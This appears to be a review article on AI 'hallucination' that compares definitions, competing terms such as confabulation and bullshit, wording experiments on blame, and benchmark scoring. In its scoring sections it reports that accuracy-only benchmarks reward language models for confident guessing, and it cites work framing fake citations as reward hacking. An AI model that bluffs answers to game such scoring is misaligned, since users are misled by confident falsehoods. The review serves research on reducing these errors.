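| What the paper counts as a hallucination | Papers |
|---|---|
| A confident factual error | 32 (35%) |
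| Any factual error, confident or not | 36 (40%) |
| Output unfaithful to a supplied text | 19 (21%) |
| Output that contradicts itself | 4 (4%) |

In this sample, "hallucination" mainly means factual error and less often unfaithfulness. Schmidtová and colleagues found the reverse. The two samples cover different subjects and periods, so neither result can be generalized to the whole field.

Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors, meaning wrong answers with no explicit sign of doubt, should count as hallucinations. Readers have no reason to check such an answer, whereas they can see the uncertainty in one like "I don't know". The distinction also matters for training, because tests that mark declining to answer as an error can reward guessing.

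They surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before telling them about this proposal. All but one agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work. The sample is small, and people readily agree that a distinction is worth making when a survey asks about it. Still, the answers make it seem more likely that researchers knew of the distinction but followed the field's existing benchmarks and habits than that the broad word had hidden it from them.

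### The re-asking test

Kim and colleagues also want to separate errors that a model can correct from those that it cannot. To do this, they ask the same question again in different ways without adding any hints. They used 30 rewordings, several instructions about the form of the answer and five settings for the randomness of the output. If the model answers the original question correctly, the test does not apply. Otherwise the question receives one of three labels:

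- **Semantic illusion**: at least one of the re-askings produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty**: no re-asking produces the correct answer, but at least one response admits doubt.
- **Confabulation**: every response is wrong and none admits doubt.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and a model dates it to 1931. If one rewording of the question produces 1932, the error is a semantic illusion. If none does, the error is a confabulation, unless the model answers "I don't know" to one of the rewordings, in which case it is classed as expressed uncertainty.

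"Semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" comes from neurology, and the paper uses it only for errors that persist, presumably because the model lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it.

Asking more rewordings of a question can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the measured rate of confabulation is an upper limit. Labels based on about ten rewordings mostly agreed with those based on all 30 (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.8).

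However, a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. For the typical semantic illusion, one model answered only 17% of rewordings correctly and the other 13%. Some of these correct answers could be lucky guesses, especially when a question has few plausible answers. The researchers kept only questions with short, unambiguous correct answers and checked that the rewordings did not make the correct answer more likely, but neither step rules out luck.

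The labels also do not always match the definition, because each label applies to a question rather than to the answer a user saw. If a model gives a confident wrong answer to the original question but admits doubt in only one of the re-askings, the label is "expressed uncertainty", which does not count as a hallucination, even though the user saw a confident error. If a model first replies "I don't know" and then answers a reworded version correctly, the formal rule labels the question a "semantic illusion", although the user saw no false statement.

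The share of errors counted as hallucinations depended on how the researchers re-asked the questions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed the model to reply "I don't know", the shares became 64%, 4% and 32%. Hallucinations, meaning semantic illusions and confabulations together, fell from 98% of errors to 68%.

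### Results for fourteen methods

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-examine 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They tested the methods on trivia and other factual questions with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The models had to answer from memory, so the results do not cover unfaithful summaries or translations. The methods received only the original questions, not the re-asked versions or the labels.

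Seven of the methods detect hallucinations by estimating the model's uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average hallucination score was highest for expressed uncertainty (0.61), followed by confabulations (0.54) and semantic illusions (0.43). A detector can therefore appear accurate by flagging answers that already express uncertainty. When the labelling included the option to admit doubt, these methods missed half of the remaining confabulations and 36% of the semantic illusions. The methods differed widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular method.

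Correction rates varied more. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that add external knowledge, for example by retrieving documents, corrected about 20% of confabulations and a larger share of semantic illusions. The paper suggests that the added information often did not include the fact the model needed.

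Results also depended on the kind of signal a method used. Looking for words of doubt in the answer worked best for expressed uncertainty and worst for confabulations, which contain no such words. Among uncertainty-based methods, those based on the network's internal activity were best at detecting confabulations. Comparing several answers for consistency worked best for correcting semantic illusions.

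One objection is that the result is circular, because a confabulation is defined as an error that rewording does not fix. The researchers reply that the gap also appears for methods that use no rewording. This answers only part of the objection, because questions that a model gets wrong dozens of times are probably harder on average, and almost any method would do worse on them.

The audit suggests that the lack of such distinctions may affect the choice of remedy. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of these had not tested whether the errors disappeared when the question was reworded.

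### Two models with 100 errors each

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and get 100 wrong. A benchmark that reports only the error rate would rank them equally, at 10%. In the table, model A's errors follow the shares that Kim and colleagues measured when models had no option to admit doubt, while model B's shares are hypothetical. The last two rows apply the paper's average correction rates and assume that the methods flag every error.

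| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusions | 62 | 20 |
| Confabulations | 36 | 75 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2 | 5 |
| All errors corrected by uncertainty-based methods | about 20 | about 9 |
| Confabulations corrected with external knowledge | about 7 | 15 |

For model A, the developers could start with the cheaper methods, which use what the model already contains. Rewording each question and taking the majority answer would not be enough, because in a typical semantic illusion most rewordings still produce a wrong answer. Model B more often lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it, so its developers would do better to supply documents or retrain the model.

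Model B's developers could also let it decline to answer. In the experiment, the added instruction moved about nine in ten confabulations to other categories, nearly all to expressed uncertainty. At that rate, model B would have about 8 confabulations instead of 75. Its users would probably see a smaller improvement, because a question in the experiment changed category if the model admitted doubt even once when re-asked. Model B would still fail to answer those questions, so its error rate would stay at 10% on any test that counts "I don't know" as wrong.

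## The arguments for "confabulation", "fabrication" and other names

Critics have four main complaints about using "hallucination" for AI output: it implies perception, stigmatises patients, makes software seem to have a mind, and takes blame off the company that built the software. The first is about what the word means, but the other three are about its effects on people who hear it, so they need evidence as well as argument.

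### Perception

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, give the usual version of the argument from perception:

1. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus, such as hearing a voice in an empty room.
2. Language models have no sensory experiences.
3. A model's false statement is therefore not a hallucination, and the word misdescribes how the statement came about.

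The argument's conclusion is weak because a technical term can drop part of its everyday meaning. The name "computer virus", for example, misleads hardly anyone into thinking that the program makes people ill. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, agree that metaphors for language models need care. They keep "hallucination" because they think researchers adopted it widely for a good reason, which is that it points to an important phenomenon. But its popularity shows only that people needed a name for the phenomenon, not that this name was a good choice.

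The analogy also suits some systems better than others. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) reject "hallucination" for chatbots but find it more fitting for speech recognition. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, sometimes inserts words that nobody spoke, especially when a recording contains silence or unclear speech. People who hear voices are also more prone to perceive words in ambiguous sounds. Whisper's invented passages often repeat themselves, and 38% contain harmful material such as violence or sexual innuendo. The voices that patients hear are often repetitive and threatening too. De Boer and colleagues stress that only the outputs are alike, since Whisper calculates probabilities from features of the sound rather than hearing it.

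Another version of the objection does not depend on consciousness. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the philosopher Michael Townsen Hicks and colleagues use the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. The dagger is a lapse because Macbeth's eyesight normally informs him about his surroundings. They argue that ChatGPT cannot lapse in this way, because it only ever produces humanlike text and so has no such connection to the world. This applies well to a model answering from memory, but less well to a chatbot that first retrieves documents, because its answer can match or depart from them.

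### Stigma

The psychiatrist Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre, called "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. The word would cause stigma only if readers connected a chatbot's absurd answers with people who hallucinate, and then thought worse of those people. Both steps are plausible, but confirming them would take a study of attitudes towards patients.

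The blog post *"Confabulating" instead of "hallucinating" in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?* recommends "confabulation" partly to spare people who hallucinate. But "confabulation" is also a clinical term. Smith and colleagues list dementia, brain injury, stroke and schizophrenia among the conditions in which patients confabulate, and they list schizophrenia among those in which patients hallucinate. The change would therefore affect people who confabulate, including some who also hallucinate.

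One advantage of "confabulation" is that few people know it, and readers who don't know the clinical term can't associate it with patients. Smith and colleagues, however, count the word's unfamiliarity as a drawback. The advantage would weaken if the word became popular.

### The appearance of a mind

The word "hallucinate" normally applies only to something with a mind. In United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), Tshilidzi Marwala argues that readers may therefore picture a chatbot as a mind that has briefly lost touch with reality, and then trust or fear it too much. He adds that the word makes a predictable fault seem mysterious, which distracts from causes such as incomplete training data.

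Researchers might be susceptible too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Ibrahim and Cheng found a growing share of anthropomorphic sentences in computer science abstracts. It warns that such language may narrow the approaches researchers consider. This warning is similar to Agre's suspicion about AI's vocabulary and is just as hard to test.

The obvious reply is that people often use mental words loosely. A driver who says the car "refuses to start" does not believe that it has a will. Whether "hallucinate" works the same way depends on how readers understand it, not on its dictionary definition.

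### Blame

Critics argue that the word "hallucination" makes readers think of a model's error as an illness or a lapse and hold its makers less responsible, although the makers chose the process that produces its true and false statements alike. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu wrote in a 2023 essay, which The Wire Science republished, that ChatGPT is behaving exactly as designed when it gives Mars a population of 2.5 billion. Marwala complains that the word lets developers and companies "off the hook".

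It is doubtful that describing false output as a malfunction clears the makers of blame. People tend to blame the manufacturer when a car's brakes fail, so the description could just as easily increase the blame. "Exactly as designed" is also too strong if it means that the makers wanted the Mars answer. They can be responsible for such answers without having intended them, because they chose a method that foreseeably produces them. They have tried to reduce these answers with further training, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as only partly successful.

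### Experiments on wording

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling the same false answer a "hallucination" or an "error" changes readers' trust or whom they blame. Several experiments have tested human-sounding descriptions of AI more generally.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed people in the United States before and after they read seven or eight pages of articles about AI. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content. One version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". After dropping people who did poorly on a reading test, they had 815 responses:

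| Reading material | Human-sounding | Plain |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 175 | 162 |
| Recommendation systems | 191 | 190 |
| Warnings about the dangers of AI (unedited) | 97 in total | |

In one of the survey's questions about blame, a restaurant's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours and a customer arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. Other questions covered losing control of AI, replacing human workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The human-sounding version had little or no effect on any of these views. The warnings did change people's views, so the survey could detect a shift. They also led participants to describe chatbots in more human terms.

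This counts against a large immediate effect but, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't rule out a gradual one. Many participants had presumably been reading about AI "hallucinations" for years before the experiment. The edits also changed many phrases at once, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of any single word.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024) found a similar result for trust. The study showed 954 people either human-sounding or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust the products with human-sounding descriptions, and the type of product seemed to matter more.

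The best evidence that wording affects blame comes from *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025). Students read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which one person dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while the other treats the chatbot more as an instrument of the company. The 122 students in the final sample then rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

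| Average responsibility | Chatbot as agent | Chatbot as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The chatbot | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages barely differ, but they are a poor summary because the ratings bunched at values such as 0, 50 and 100. Petersen and Almor instead used a regression for ordered ratings that also accounted for the students' experience with AI. In this analysis, the agent version led students to hold the company less responsible, and led those with little AI experience to hold the chatbot more responsible. Both results fit the critics' argument. However, Petersen and Almor had expected the wording to sway inexperienced students more, and its effect on the company's rating was stronger among experienced ones. The finding needs replication because the sample was small and the company's raw average was slightly higher with the agent version.

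In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions credited the models with more developed thought and emotion. Videos presenting them as machines or tools did not change those beliefs. A video is a much bigger intervention than one noun, but Tech Monitor describes a working paper from Saarland University and the Max Planck Institute in which the choice among terms such as "AI" and "algorithm" could also affect how people saw a system.

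*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), an experiment on chatbots' apologies, found that 17.5% of responses to a hallucination expressed distrust, compared with 9.2% of responses to a factual error. The chatbots made different mistakes in the two cases, so the figures do not show that the label caused the distrust.

### Confabulation

Patients who confabulate fill gaps in memory with false accounts that they believe. Asked about yesterday, someone with severe amnesia might describe a plausible day that never happened. A model that lacks a fact often produces a plausible substitute in much the same way. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, preferred "confabulate" in a 2023 lecture at MIT, according to the blog post *Three simple examples of LLM confabulations*. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, Vannacci (2026) argues that "hallucination" wrongly places the error in perception.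 He also suggests separating ordinary from delusional confabulation for clinical use.

"Confabulation" avoids the objection about perception, but it does less to avoid suggesting a mind, because it replaces false perception with false memory. De Boer and colleagues, who support the term, point out that language models have no memory of personal experiences. The clinical definition also specifies that the patient does not intend to deceive, which would be odd to specify about software that is incapable of intent.

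Smith and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They replied that they do not attribute human traits to language models and only want a metaphor that fits the technology better. But they compare a language model to the left half of a brain working without the right half, and a human supervisor to the missing half. This encourages readers to attribute human traits to the model, and doctors have good reason to check a chatbot's answers whether or not the comparison is apt.

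"Confabulation" does nothing to direct attention to the maker, either. People do not usually blame anyone when a patient confabulates.

### Fabrication, bullshit and plainer words

"Fabrication" is an everyday word with no link to perception or illness. It suits an invented court case or reference, but not a common misconception that a model learned from its training data, since the model did not make that up. It can also suggest deliberate fraud, as in "fabricated evidence", and so imply that the software has intentions. Marwala's version, "data-driven fabrication", reduces this risk by pointing to the data.

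The case for "bullshit" draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used the word for speech produced without concern for the truth. Liars, by contrast, have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Bergstrom and Ogbunu's 2023 essay in Undark, *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating, It's Bullshitting*, calls "confabulation" the more apt of the psychiatric terms but settles on "bullshit". Hicks and colleagues (2024) developed the argument in an academic paper. They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind, but the case for the hard kind depends on contested views about whether software can have intentions.

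*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that larger models' internal probabilities are a reasonable guide to whether an answer to a multiple-choice question is correct, which raises doubt about whether their output is indifferent to truth. Hicks and colleagues can reply that a bullshitter may be right more often than chance, because true statements tend to be convincing. That reply preserves their argument but makes the word "bullshit" less useful. If everything a chatbot produces is bullshit, including its correct answers, the term cannot distinguish a model that is wrong 1% of the time from one that is wrong half the time. Müller and colleagues add that whatever the name, users still encounter confident falsehoods and must decide what to do about them.

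"Bullshit" has a clearer advantage in assigning blame, because it presents false output as a result of the design. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes Mills and Angell's suggestion, "AI mirage", which instead draws attention to the user, who sees understanding or reliability that is not there.

"Error" has the fewest unwanted associations but is also the least specific, since it covers a slip in arithmetic as well as an invented biography. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* objects that "hallucination" already lumps together problems as different as missing source material and unclear prompts. "Error" would lump together even more. Østergaard and Nielbo instead proposed specific names from logic, such as "non sequitur" and "hasty generalization". Juliani, in *Large Language Models Don't "Hallucinate"*, is content with "making things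 up".

| Name | Implies that the software perceives | Is a clinical term | Suggests that the software has a mind | Points to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confabulation | No | Yes | Yes, through memory and belief | No |
| Fabrication | No | No | Yes, if it sounds deliberate | No |
| Bullshit | No | No | Only in the "hard" sense | Yes, as a result of design |
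| Mirage | No, the user does | No | No | No |
| Error | No | No | Hardly | No |

Replacing "hallucination" with another noun may not be enough. In Petersen and Almor's story, saying that the chatbot "made an error" may have reduced the company's share of the blame, even though "error" is the plainest word in the table.

### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Even researchers who have adopted "confabulation" use it for different things. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each token. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Farquhar and colleagues exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from faulty data, which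 they say have a different cause.

Their method for detecting confabulations follows from this definition. It samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, and groups those with the same meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. The method then calculates the semantic entropy

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. A simplified version uses the share of the samples with that meaning. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, H is about 0.67. A high value is a warning that the model may be confabulating.

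Farquhar and colleagues tested this on 30 combinations of models and tasks. A score of 1 means every wrong answer ranked above every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, against 0.69 for a measure based on exact wording. The test counted errors of every kind, so it did not show directly how many were arbitrary. The researchers inferred that confabulations were a major source of error because rival methods, which can also pick up consistent mistakes, did worse.

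Kim and colleagues use the word almost the other way round, for confident errors that persist under every rewording, although Yarin Gal of Oxford is an author of both papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applies it to the whole class of confident falsehoods. The three usages classify the same wrong answers differently:

| Wrong answer | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | NIST |
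|---|---|---|---|
| Varies: the model names G12D on some attempts and the correct G12C on others | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |
| Does not vary: the model dates a bridge that opened in 1932 to 1931, however the question is worded | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

The two research definitions are not exact opposites, because an answer could meet both. One model in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments gave a different wrong answer each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does. This is confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, and it could also be by Kim and colleagues', depending on the result of the latter's re-asking test.

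Other researchers have added to the confusion. Kim and colleagues use the question about Moses and the ark to illustrate semantic illusion, but de Boer and colleagues use it to illustrate confabulation. De Boer and colleagues also exclude falsehoods learned from bad training data, because they consider the model merely misinformed in those cases, whereas Kim and colleagues would include them if they persisted after rewording. In *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific texts, "confabulation" means fluent, plausible writing with subtle inaccuracies. Its builders planted these on purpose, for example by changing "DNA" to "RNA", although someone who confabulates in the clinical sense doesn't know the account is false. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* keeps Farquhar and colleagues' emphasis on arbitrary answers but treats "fabrication"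 as a synonym for "confabulation".

These differences matter when choosing a detector. If a model gives the same wrong date every time, the semantic entropy is zero and the method does not flag the error. A developer who reads that semantic entropy detects confabulations, and who has Kim and colleagues' definition in mind, might expect it to catch the model's most persistent errors, including this one.

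## How the scoring of hallucination tests affects what models learn

Disputes over the definition of hallucination are mostly about which answers are wrong. Test designers also have to decide how many points "I don't know" is worth, and that choice has more influence than the definition on whether a model learns to guess.

### What four well-known tests ask

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions invite common misconceptions, for example about the effects of cracking your knuckles a lot. An answer counts as truthful if it states no falsehood, even if it is just "I have no comment", so they also score whether answers are informative. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, while people were truthful on 94%. TruthfulQA mainly catches falsehoods that models pick up from people, not invented court cases or references.

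HaluEval, which Junyi Li and colleagues built in 2023, tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations. The model labels answers, lines of dialogue and summaries as hallucinated or not, and its score is the share it labels correctly. A model can score well on this test and still hallucinate often in its own writing. ChatGPT wrote most of the false examples on request, but the benchmark also includes ordinary ChatGPT responses that people labelled. Mickus, Zosa and colleagues (2024) point out in *SemEval-2024 Task 6* that these annotators had to search the internet for facts and did not always judge a response against its input.

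Mickus and colleagues organised SHROOM, a competition in which 42 teams built programs to detect hallucinations. The organisers collected 4,000 translations, paraphrases and dictionary definitions written by models. Five annotators judged whether a reference text supported everything in each one, and the majority decided the correct label. A true but unsupported detail therefore counted as a hallucination. The organisers ranked programs by accuracy, and broke ties by how closely a program's stated probabilities followed the share of annotators who saw a hallucination. The annotators were divided on about 30% of the items. They disagreed, for example, over whether "cigarette" covers anything that people smoke or only tobacco. Even the best programs scored no better than if they had guessed on the difficult items.

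SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short factual questions. A grading model labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) credit SimpleQA's builders with suggesting a score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. But developers often quote only accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly.

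| Test | Task | What counts as wrong | Treatment of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answer a question that invites a misconception | A false statement | Truthful but not informative |
| HaluEval | Label a given text | The wrong label | Not an option |
| SHROOM | Label a given text | A label that differs from the majority's | Not an option, but stated probabilities break ties |
| SimpleQA | Answer a short factual question | An answer that contradicts the reference answer | Recorded separately, but worth nothing in accuracy |

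### Why accuracy rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong or blank one. A student who is 30% sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by writing it down and nothing by leaving a blank. Guessing is better even at 1%, so leaving a blank is never the best choice. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits doubt.

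Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for an unhelpful response, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations. The researchers conclude that adding more hallucination tests will not stop models from hallucinating, because a model trained to decline to answer scores lower on almost every other test. By contrast, a single test could be enough to stop a model from starting its replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores on other tests.

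A scoring rule influences a model only through its developers' decisions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. However, developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper published in *Nature*.

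Scoring affects what models learn more directly when a benchmark is also used as training data. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) gives the example of training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The training method samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Only a number that matches the reference answer gets a reward, so a response that admits doubt scores no better than a wrong number, and the method reinforces lucky guesses.

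The *Nature* paper compares two OpenAI models, and the one with higher accuracy also makes more errors. The last row of the table subtracts one point for each wrong answer.

| SimpleQA result | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Correct minus wrong | −56.2 | −4.8 |

o4-mini scores 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.08 points per wrong answer, would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

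### Matching the penalty to a confidence threshold

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number from 0 to just under 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

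This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model does best by following the instruction. When t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 30% sure then earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 by guessing, and would do better to decline. When t is 0.5 the penalty is 1 and the same guess earns −0.4. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

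Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and earlier versions of the American SAT used them. The proposal adds that test builders would state the penalty in the question itself, which the *Nature* paper calls an "open rubric", and would do so in mainstream benchmarks as well as in specialised hallucination tests. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline when the penalty is high. GPT-5-mini behaved roughly like this. When told that there was no penalty for errors, it declined only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions, down from 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right.

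Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the scoring rule affects which techniques look worth adopting. They had four frontier models answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy, the ordinary score (GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the technique. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the technique raised all four models' scores, including GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

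Applying the penalty seems to matter more here than stating it. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, the technique still raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the penalty mostly helped GPT-5 when it wasn't using the technique, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the technique, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment compared techniques on finished models, so it did not test whether changing benchmarks would lead developers to train models that hallucinate less.

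### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues argue separately that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Scoring cannot explain why models produce plausible falsehoods in the first place.

1. Imagine a program that has to sort statements into valid and false ones. Half of the statements come from the true training text, and the other half are random picks from the plausible falsehoods.
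2. Any language model can serve as this program. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods.
3. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to falsehoods or too little to valid statements. Either way, its own output will contain errors.

The result is a lower limit:

share of false output ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes − |V|/|E| − δ

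Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text exceed the probability threshold. δ is small when the model is calibrated, which means its probabilities match actual frequencies. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities.

Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that its training text never mentions, and a guess would be wrong about 364 times in 365. The paper estimates the share of such unseen facts with a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had proved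 a similar result for models without prompts or the option to reply "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) has since derived additional lower bounds on the rate of such errors.

The claim covers pretrained models, and developers can reduce these errors later by training a model to decline to answer. It also explains some hallucinations better than others. The titles of published works tend to appear many times, in reference lists and on authors' web pages, so counting facts that appear once would predict few invented references, but chatbots are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues reply that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. This is consistent with the mathematics, which sets only a minimum rate of hallucination, but it means that invented references need a different explanation.

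### Objections to both claims

Ackermann and Emanuilov argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that hallucination is inherent in the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They say that a transformer always has to continue the text, has no internal representation of what it knows, and fills gaps in its data with whatever keeps the text coherent. If they are right, better incentives would change how often a model guesses but would not remove the cause. As evidence, they cite their own experiments, in which an external module prevented every false answer by checking statements and blocking unsupported ones.

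A reply of "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, however, and GPT-5-mini gave non-answers to most SimpleQA questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov allow that a model can learn such replies as a pattern, but deny that it can tell when they are appropriate. This denial is too strong, because Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy method can detect many errors just by comparing a model's own answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov's argument is stronger against the hope that scoring alone can eliminate hallucination, since no reward can supply a missing fact. They also treat OpenAI's position as a theory about incentives, although much of the 2025 paper is about errors that arise before anyone rewards the model for guessing.

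Computer scientists have also proved that no language model can be right about every possible input. Müller and colleagues conclude that, if the proof is correct, developers can only manage hallucination, not eliminate it. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a fixed list of facts and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". The disagreement is partly about what people want from a model, because few would use such a program as a chatbot.

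*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, missing knowledge and a reward for guessing, without separating them experimentally. Its design compares questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to produce the fact in both cases, but the honest reply is different.

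Müller and colleagues list preference training as another possible source of pressure to guess, because raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, so its overall effect is uncertain. If raters reward confident answers, changing the benchmarks would not remove that reward.

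### Tests that penalise errors

The company Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It tells models to answer only if they are confident, gives them no access to documents or the web, and reports two figures besides accuracy:

- **Hallucination rate** is the share of the questions the model did not get right on which it gave a wrong answer, rather than a partly correct one or none.
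- **Net score** is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining counts as 0.

The net score uses Kalai and colleagues' rule with t set at 0.5, except that the instructions omit the penalty. Only three of the 36 models in the launch paper scored above zero. GPT-5 had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate.

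Scores are now far higher, but different models still lead on accuracy and hallucination rate. In the latest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and net score, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) |
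|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | at most about 65% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | 4% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | about 12% | at most about 4% |
| Net score | 67 | at most 64 |

Fable's rate of 57% means that when it fails to give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one 57% of the time. It does not mean that most of its answers are false. Someone who can check the answers might choose Fable, but others might prefer Gemini.

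A model can get a higher net score without getting better at declining to answer. Claude 4.1 Opus, which led in 2025 with a score of 4.8, had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of about 49%. The current leader's hallucination rate is no lower, although the company has since removed the easiest questions. The leading score rose because models can answer more questions correctly, just as some safety benchmarks mainly measure capability.

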